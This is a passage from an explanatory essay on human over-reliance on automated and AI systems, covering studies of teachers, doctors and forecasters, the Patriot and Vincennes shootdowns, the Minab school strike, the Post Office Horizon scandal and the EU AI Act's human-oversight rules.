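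But this explanation doesn't fit all the ratings. Teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both cases, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh, so they can't have deferred to the AI simply because they thought it more able. Teachers also gave these ratings after making their decision, so one who had let a harsh grade stand may have justified it by rating the grader highly. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive.

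The teachers were unenthusiastic about AI grading in general. On a scale from −5 to 5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and close to zero for whether it could grade fairly. In Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou told PsyPost that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant.

The teachers' reasons for distrust may explain why. Among those who wrote comments expressing reservations, three in four were worried about moral or ethical matters, such as whether AI could take account of a pupil's illness or family troubles, while only one in four mentioned technical limits. A teacher can think that AI can't understand a child's circumstances and still expect it to count right answers correctly, which was the whole task in this experiment.

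Different teachers may also have been responsible for the two results. The figures are averages over hundreds of people, and the ones who disliked AI most may not have been the ones who deferred to it. This would reconcile the experiment with Beck and colleagues' finding, because a group can be sceptical on average while its more enthusiastic members miss more errors.

The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but no clear effect on their counterparts. Monash Business School describes the youngest and most tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. However, the estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the groups differ.

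A low opinion of a particular assistant doesn't always stop people from following its advice. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. Some may have preferred the same answer anyway, and others may have followed the advice because they had no better idea of their own.

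### Self-confidence

A person who disagrees with an AI has to decide which of them is more likely to be right, so they need an accurate view of their own ability as well as the AI's.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each choose between two diagnoses and make their mistakes independently. The doctor is right in 90% of cases and the AI in 80%. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the doctor is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and only the AI is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, so the doctor is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or about 69%.

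Now suppose she believes that she is right only 70% of the time. She would then expect to be right and the AI wrong in 14% of cases, and the reverse in 24%, so she would expect to be right in only 37% of their disagreements. If she always defers to the AI, her accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. She over-relies on the AI without overtrusting it, because she judges its accuracy correctly but underestimates her own. Lowering her trust in the AI would fix her decisions, but she would then underestimate both the AI and herself.

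As expected, experiments find that people rely less on automation when they are more confident in their own judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 decisions, made by 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, on a five-point scale, the lower their odds of switching to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). If the ratio applies to each point on the scale, someone with a 50% chance of switching at one level of confidence would have a 37% chance at the next level up. The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so confidence seems to matter beyond accuracy. However, the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and 27 people is a small sample.

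*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. Among people who had asked for advice on a planning task, those who were more confident in their own planning submitted answers less similar to the AI's, and those who were more confident in the AI submitted more similar ones. The two kinds of confidence did not interact, so greater confidence in the AI went with about the same increase in reliance regardless of how confident people were in their own planning.

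Confidence helps only if it matches ability. In the quiz games of *AI, Take the Wheel*, strong teams tended to ignore useful help and weak teams tended to follow bad answers, while middling teams best avoided both extremes. The strong teams had good reason to trust their own answers, but evidently did so too often.

One remedy would be to raise or lower people's self-confidence as needed. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates that perfect control over self-confidence, which it describes as unrealistic, could improve performance by 47.6% where people rely too little and by 51.6% where they rely too much. A system would also have to detect when a person's first answer was wrong, and a system that could do this could point out the error instead of adjusting the person's confidence.

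### Rejecting algorithms after seeing them err

Many people make the opposite mistake and reject a system that performs better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that show how this can happen. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business-school applicants later did. They chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some saw feedback on 15 of the model's forecasts, some on 15 of their own, some on both and some on neither.

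The model's forecasts were clearly better than the participants', with a correlation of 0.53 with the real results compared with 0.16. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, although participants made almost twice as much error as the model. Across the studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they too tended to avoid it.

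Confidence ratings suggest that people judge a model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first study, people who had no feedback rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5, and those who saw only the model's results rated it at 2.5. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Before seeing the model perform, people were more confident in it than in their own forecasts, and they turned away from it only after watching it make mistakes.

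Dietvorst and colleagues' second study also provides some of the best evidence that self-confidence affects reliance, because the researchers altered it through randomly assigned payment rules. They paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, and the rest under stricter rules. The lenient rule raised people's confidence in their own forecasts from 2.7 to 3.2, left their confidence in the model about the same and made them less likely to choose the model. The model remained the better choice under every rule.

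### When people follow and when they reject

In six later experiments, reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This does not contradict the earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also favoured the model if they had not yet seen it make mistakes.

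The type of task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (*d* = 0.27, about a quarter of a standard deviation). If either condition was missing, they preferred humans by a larger margin (*d* = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews. The teachers' behaviour fits this pattern if they saw marking against a checklist as a mechanical job, whatever they thought of AI grading as a whole.

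Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a modest average aversion among consumers (*d* = −0.21). They argue that consumers' resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

People can prefer AI to humans without over-relying on it, however. Most of these comparisons show which adviser people favour but not whether they accept its mistakes. People may also ignore both. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and a supposed human, and many made little use of either.

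Which tendency prevails probably depends mostly on how visible the errors are. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the true result beside each forecast. The model missed by 23 percentiles on average in the first study, so almost every forecast looked at least slightly wrong. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion, however, may never find out. The same person could abandon a good forecasting model after seeing a few misses and keep trusting a worse diagnostic tool whose misses stay hidden. But people sometimes keep relying on a system even when they can see its errors, as did the participants who kept following the unhelpful assistant.

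People also faced different choices in these experiments, and it's easy to reject a system in principle and then accept its outputs one at a time. Dietvorst and colleagues usually asked people to choose between the model and themselves for a whole set of forecasts, before seeing any of its answers to the new cases. The teachers and the emissions checkers already had an answer in front of them and had to act to change it.

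Giving people some control over an algorithm's forecasts makes them more willing to use it, even when they know it is imperfect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that this works even if people can change the forecasts only slightly. Their greater willingness is useful when the algorithm forecasts better than they do. But slight control does little to protect them from the algorithm's worst errors, since someone who can adjust a forecast by only five points cannot correct one that is off by thirty.

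## How organisations build reliance into work

An employer usually decides how long workers can spend on each case, how easily they can overrule a system, and what happens to them if they make a mistake. These decisions can lead even skilled workers who distrust machines to rely on them too much.

### Defaults, time and the order of work

A default determines what happens if nobody acts. A bank's software might hold a suspicious payment until a clerk releases it, or send it unless a clerk stops it. If the clerk is distracted, holding the payment causes a delay, while sending it may lose a customer's savings.

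Sometimes relying on the machine should be the default. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from US aircraft carriers. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy has good evidence that the computer does this better because launches are much the same every time, but few office or battlefield decisions are so uniform.

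Heavy caseloads can also leave too little time for checking. Suppose a benefits officer needs 12 minutes to check a recommendation properly and has 480 minutes in a day. She can check 40 cases. If her quota is 120, she must either sign off 80 unread or spend only four minutes on each, which may be too little to find any errors. In the checking condition, a quota raises *c*, because each check takes time from another case. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said time pressure was one reason they had stopped reviewing agents' actions.

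Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave part of it to others. This also happens when people share a task with a machine. If one reviewer catches 80% of errors, two equally careful reviewers working independently would catch 96%. But if each relaxes and catches only 50%, together they would catch 75%, fewer than one careful reviewer.

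Employers can also decide whether staff see a system's advice before or after making their own judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from an AI that gave wrong advice. They were less accurate when they saw the advice before making a judgement. The participants were lay people, so officials who handle such cases every day might behave differently. Making staff judge first uses up much of the time employers hope the system will save.

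### How the US Army came to trust Patriot

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army came to prefer the system's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to mistake for one another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

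In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle every step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army considered the results a great success. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

The Army also reduced crews' training and experience after the war. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that tests had shown Patriot misidentifying objects, but that the training did not include these findings. Official inquiries later criticised the Army for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Operators therefore overtrusted Patriot partly because the Army had taught them to and had not told them about its known faults.

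### The 2003 friendly-fire incidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Afterwards, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired.

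The safeguard failed when radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley says the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

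Automatic mode does not explain all of the incidents. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of them Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. Requiring a human to approve each shot gives little protection if the human has learnt to approve whatever the system proposes.

In a public summary of its classified report, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortcomings. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones worked very badly, as many exercises had shown. Air-defence units did not share enough information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating rules, displays and software did not suit the war, because they were largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust them. The first two problems would have made mistakes more likely even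 with sceptical operators. The Board also cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

The Board thought that the automatic approach would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired at (18%) were friendly aircraft, although the units shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every real missile, even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the missile warnings. An operator could therefore rightly believe that Patriot almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile and still trust a missile warning far too much.

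Automatic engagement also had benefits. The Board judged that Patriot stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Giving operators more control could have let a missile through.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq launched no more missiles, so the rule caused no harm, but the change shows that an organisation can go from relying on a system too much to relying on it too little within days.

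### AEGIS and the Vincennes

Like Patriot, the US Navy's AEGIS system can detect, track and fire on threats automatically, but the Navy organises its use differently. Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track, and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Patriot engagement crew, by contrast, consisted of two people in a van. Navy training also stresses the sailors' own responsibility, and a 1991 manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may fail.

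The same manual tells crews to assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not give the correct response. So an organisation can teach people to doubt a machine without making them slower to fire.

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from a joint civilian and military airfield. The crew identified it as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, although it was climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported at the time that they had also misread its speed.

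The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) found that AEGIS had worked as designed and collected accurate data. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his decision to fire. The system had the correct altitude, but the people reporting it to him got it wrong.

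The crew misread good data, but the AEGIS equipment made this easier. Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified the aircraft as civilian, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewing the investigation, wrote that AEGIS could not identify types of aircraft and left this to human judgement. The F-14 label probably came from a military identification signal. A sailor had aimed the receiver at the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner, so it may have picked up the signal from another aircraft. The chairman also recommended examining a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

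He doubted that the altitude error was decisive. The aircraft was heading towards the ship, had not answered warnings and would have counted as a possible enemy even without the F-14 label. As the country's most senior military officer, he had reason to defend the captain. Still, the Navy's emphasis on human judgement left the decision to a crew who already expected an attack, and that expectation may have mattered more than their attitude to AEGIS.

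### What the comparison can establish

The two cases show that similar machines can fail under different forms of organisation, but they do not show which form causes fewer deaths. The incidents happened 15 years apart, in different wars and with different threats. Kahn and colleagues chose them because they illustrate the problem. A fair comparison would need to count how often each service fired correctly, held fire correctly and narrowly avoided a mistake. The Navy's 1991 manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is poor evidence of how that crew had trained.

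Swapping the two arrangements might not have prevented either disaster. More people could have discussed the Tornado, but they would have had less than ten seconds to do so. On the Vincennes, an automatic mode might have fired sooner or not at all, depending on the rules its operators had set.

In a 2006 test, the Army added a coordination centre to the Patriot battalion, similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy AEGIS cruiser. Hawley reports that simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still far too common. The soldiers had completed the planned training sessions without reaching the required standard, so the test could not show what a well-trained centre would achieve. It suggests, however, that adding people is not enough if they lack the skill to challenge the system.

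### Losing the skill to check

Hawley's main conclusion from 35 years with Patriot is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The crew has a button to stop a launch but cannot tell when to use it.

An employer can make staff reliant on automation by preventing them from ever acquiring the skill to do the task well. The Army regularly moved Patriot crews to other jobs before they could become proficient, and it had put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley argues that automation frequently increases the need for training, although managers often expect the opposite. Operators have to understand both the task and how the software makes decisions, and they get fewer chances to learn either by doing the work.

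Staff can also lose skills, as may have happened to the doctors who began using AI in colonoscopy. The effect could be greater for new staff. If software handles the routine cases that trainees used to learn from, the employer may have nobody able to supervise the software once the experienced staff retire. The software would seem to work well in its first years, because people who learnt without it would still be catching its mistakes.

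Simulators can replace some of the lost practice, but Hawley notes that it is hard to train people for extreme situations, which are when they need to step in. Patriot's later tests went worst when events departed from the script. The Defense Science Board recommended training with confusing scenarios and surprises. An employer can also have staff do some cases without the system and measure their results, which would reveal a loss of skill before an accident does. This slows the work, so managers under pressure to cut costs are likely to drop it.

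### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US missiles destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports the deaths of 120 pupils and 36 adults. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

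Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had relied too much on AI in the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines intelligence from many sources and helps plan strikes. Some of these staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it is not clear why. If this account is correct, they overtrusted Maven by assuming it had a function it lacked, and took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound.

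The officials also described organisational causes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm prevention staff by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Bloomberg had reported that an analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database.

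A careful check would have had a good chance of finding the mistake, because commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings, and the school had its own website. In the checking condition, *d* was therefore probably high, but the organisation had left few people and little time to check. The Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised questions about the site.

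Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence and has reportedly caught some already. Staff now have better grounds to expect warnings from Maven, which also gives them a new reason not to look for errors themselves.

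Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Manson and Chang's *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said that a human makes the final decision and that he believed this principle had been followed. We can learn little about reliance from that, because a human also had the final say in some of the Patriot incidents. A critic quoted in the article warns that fast targeting could turn human approval into a "rubber stamp".

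Others reject the emphasis on AI. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites former military officials who blamed humans for feeding old data to Maven. Even if old data put the school on the list, over-reliance could explain why nobody took it off. But analysts without Maven might have trusted the same data, so the press accounts cannot establish that using AI changed the outcome.

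The head of Central Command told Congress in May that the explosion was linked to a US attack. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States, and said the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon had not published its conclusions by late November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* credits the finding of over-reliance to a Bloomberg investigation. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, the evidence for over-reliance is mainly anonymous accounts, and Minab should count as a plausible but unestablished example.

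### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident people tend to blame the human nearest the machine, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

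The F/A-18 case fits her argument. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to be ready, because he had not aborted the shot. Hawley thought this unfair, since the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The causes he identified included decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

Organisations do not always blame the operator. After the Vincennes disaster, the Secretary of Defense withdrew an officer's censure, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs held Iran principally responsible. In Britain's Horizon scandal, however, the Post Office prosecuted branch operators on the evidence of faulty accounting software.

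The way an employer assigns blame can change reliance without changing trust. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a recommendation is wrong with probability *q*. She expects blame *F* if she follows it and it is wrong, and blame *O* if she overrides it and it was right. To minimise the blame she expects, she should override it only when

*q* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *O*

If a worker would be blamed equally for wrongly following a recommendation and wrongly overriding one, she will override those she thinks are more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, she must be more than 80% sure that a recommendation is wrong before she overrides it, so she will follow many that she thinks are probably wrong. Requiring a written justification only for overrides has a similar effect. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants disagreed with the AI less often when they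 had to type in a correction.

Punishing people who follow bad advice would raise *F* and lead them to override advice more often. They would also override more good advice, unless they became better at telling good advice from bad.

### Whether accountability makes people check

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid, and told some of them that they would have to justify particular aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other aspects, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. Monitoring staff on cases per hour is therefore unlikely to make them catch more errors.

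Holding people accountable for how they use automation may not reduce overreliance unless they feel accountable themselves. In an experiment with airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), imposing accountability made little difference. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

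*Check the box!* distinguishes accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision, from responsibility, which is closer to a duty to complete the task. Its participants used an AI tool to select job applicants. They checked the tool more when told that it could make errors, but not when reminded that they were responsible for the decision. Many workplaces rely on this second kind of reminder, through a policy stating that the human remains responsible.

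None of these experiments reproduces the fear of blame after a disaster, and none measured whether people kept better records without checking more. They might do so because, if a supervisor can see only whether someone ticked a box marked "reviewed", ticking it protects the reviewer about as well as a 12-minute check. Similarly, some radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study felt they had to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, whatever they thought of them. Accountability for accuracy can make people check more, at least in the laboratory, but there is no good evidence that blaming operators after accidents does the same. An employer could find out by secretly planting known errors among ordinary cases and comparing how many of them staff catch with how many they sign off as reviewed.

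### Officials and stereotypes

A human reviewer may also check some people's cases more carefully than others'. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three Dutch experiments that compared people's responses to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. Neither the first experiment, with 605 people, nor the second, with 904, found that people were more likely to follow the algorithm. In the second, however, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. This selective adherence was about as strong for a human expert's advice as for an algorithm's.

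The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither extra deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, public blame of an institution may have changed how its staff treated advice. But the civil servants may also have guessed which answers would look good, and they were not under the pressures of a real caseload.

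These experiments therefore support selective adherence among the public but not among officials. If it occurs at work, an employer that tracks only how often staff overrule a system could easily miss it. Staff might correct 80% of wrong recommendations against one group and 20% against another. If the two groups had equal numbers of wrong recommendations, the overall correction rate would be 50%, which would hide the difference.

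## How law, public claims and culture shape trust

Laws, official claims and shared beliefs can influence how much a whole society relies on a machine. A judge who has never used an accounting program may still accept its figures because the law presumes that computers work, or because a respected institution vouches for them.

### The Post Office Horizon case

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, recorded their transactions in it, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office often demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and treated the shortfall as a sign of theft or false accounting. But faults in Horizon had caused many of the shortfalls. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the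 Post Office secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. It brought these prosecutions privately, so it was the supposed victim, the prosecutor and the owner of the software.

The rules of evidence had changed just before the prosecutions began. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament repealed it. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

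The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but the presumption let it use Horizon's figures without first showing that the system worked, which section 69 would have required. The Post Office had to prove that Horizon had worked only if the subpostmaster first produced evidence that it might not have.

In *Computer says guilty*, the legal commentator David Allen Green (2023) explains that a presumption causes miscarriages of justice if it is unrealistic or if nobody can realistically be expected to rebut it. Both problems arose with Horizon. The barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Law Commission wrongly believed that most computer errors are either visible to operators or caused by them. Horizon had bugs that subpostmasters could neither see nor cause.

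Even a reliable computer system can provide weak evidence in such cases. Suppose that in one year Horizon reports a false shortfall at 1% of branches, and that 0.5% of subpostmasters steal. Among 10,000 branches, there would be 100 false shortfalls and 50 real ones. Horizon's accounts would be correct for 99% of branches, but two thirds of the shortfalls it reported would be false. Presuming that the software is correct may therefore be reasonable for a branch picked at random, but not for one picked because its accounts don't balance.

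### Why contrary evidence did not correct the error

Subpostmasters could not inspect the Post Office's software, and recounting their cash would not reveal a fault in it. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office knew about bugs but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. This left them unable to prove their claim that the computer was wrong.

Some judges would not consider that the computer might be wrong. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) includes a speech by Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, about June Tooby, who had used Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting program. She defended herself in court and explained why she thought the computer was wrong, but Beamish says the judge dismissed her explanation out of hand. Convictions could then make the software look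 more reliable, because each guilty verdict seemed to confirm that the money had gone missing.

The Post Office also fought the evidence that emerged later. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts that the magazine first published subpostmasters' stories in 2009. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed the independent investigators Second Sight, and it then spent more than £100 million resisting the subpostmasters' claims. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the public inquiry's conclusion that senior managers kept up a pretence that Horizon's figures were never wrong, although they should have known about its faults. An executive who denies known faults can lead judges, juries and the public to overtrust a system, even though the executive does not.

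It is hard to say how many convictions the presumption caused. The journalist Nick Wallis writes in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, as far as he knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. It could still have mattered, since lawyers have little reason to mention a rule that nobody is contesting. The older rule, section 69, did not reliably protect people either. Beamish described a Northumberland postmistress who was prosecuted by the Post Office in 1998, while section 69 was still in force, and learned only in 2026 that her conviction had been quashed. Section 69 was also easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. Requiring proof of reliability helps only if the software is properly tested and the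 defence can see the results.

### Convictions, the inquiry and reform

The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon was unreliable, and the Court of Appeal began overturning convictions in 2021. In 2024 Parliament passed an unprecedented Act that quashed most of the rest. By spring 2026, the largest compensation scheme had paid over £940 million to more than 11,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters*.

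Other convictions remain in dispute. The government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's reviews of these cases were running late. The first Capture conviction has gone to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office chose to oppose the appeal.

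The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. Williams (2026) wrote a year later in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes would appear together but were still "some months away". They will cover the history of Horizon, so they may clarify who believed in the software and who only claimed to.

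The presumption still applies. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not for evidence that a device merely records. The ministry put text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts in the second group, although a breathalyser also calculates its result.

Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) covers Baroness Chakrabarti's attempt to abolish the presumption. Her amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, trusting the minister to deal with the problem through court rules and guidance for prosecutors. The bill became law that spring.

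Ministers from successive governments had resisted reform because almost every criminal case involves computer evidence, and having to prove its reliability could cause long delays. Chakrabarti's version partly answers this objection by requiring proof only where someone raises a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their courts still function. Baroness Kidron raised a harder problem in the same debate, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, when she asked how people can contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it.

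Asking whether a computer was "working properly" is less useful with AI. A face-recognition program can work as its designers intended and still match the wrong person, because it deals in probabilities. For this reason, Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the ministry, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated. A proposed US federal rule would set a more relevant test. According to National Law Review, anyone offering AI output as evidence would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case.

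### Legal duties of human oversight

Some laws try to prevent over-reliance by requiring a person to supervise the machine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

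- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because reviewers who share a task may each leave part of it to the other. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

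The EU planned to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 14 specifies what overseers must be able to do, but not what share of errors they must catch. It requires only awareness of automation bias, which may not be enough. The doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI still did much worse with flawed advice. In the hiring experiment, however, telling people the tool could make errors led them to check it more.

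Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and found they generally assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests people often cannot. He argues that these policies may do harm by legitimising faulty systems. An agency can defend a controversial algorithm by saying a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that human may get the blame.

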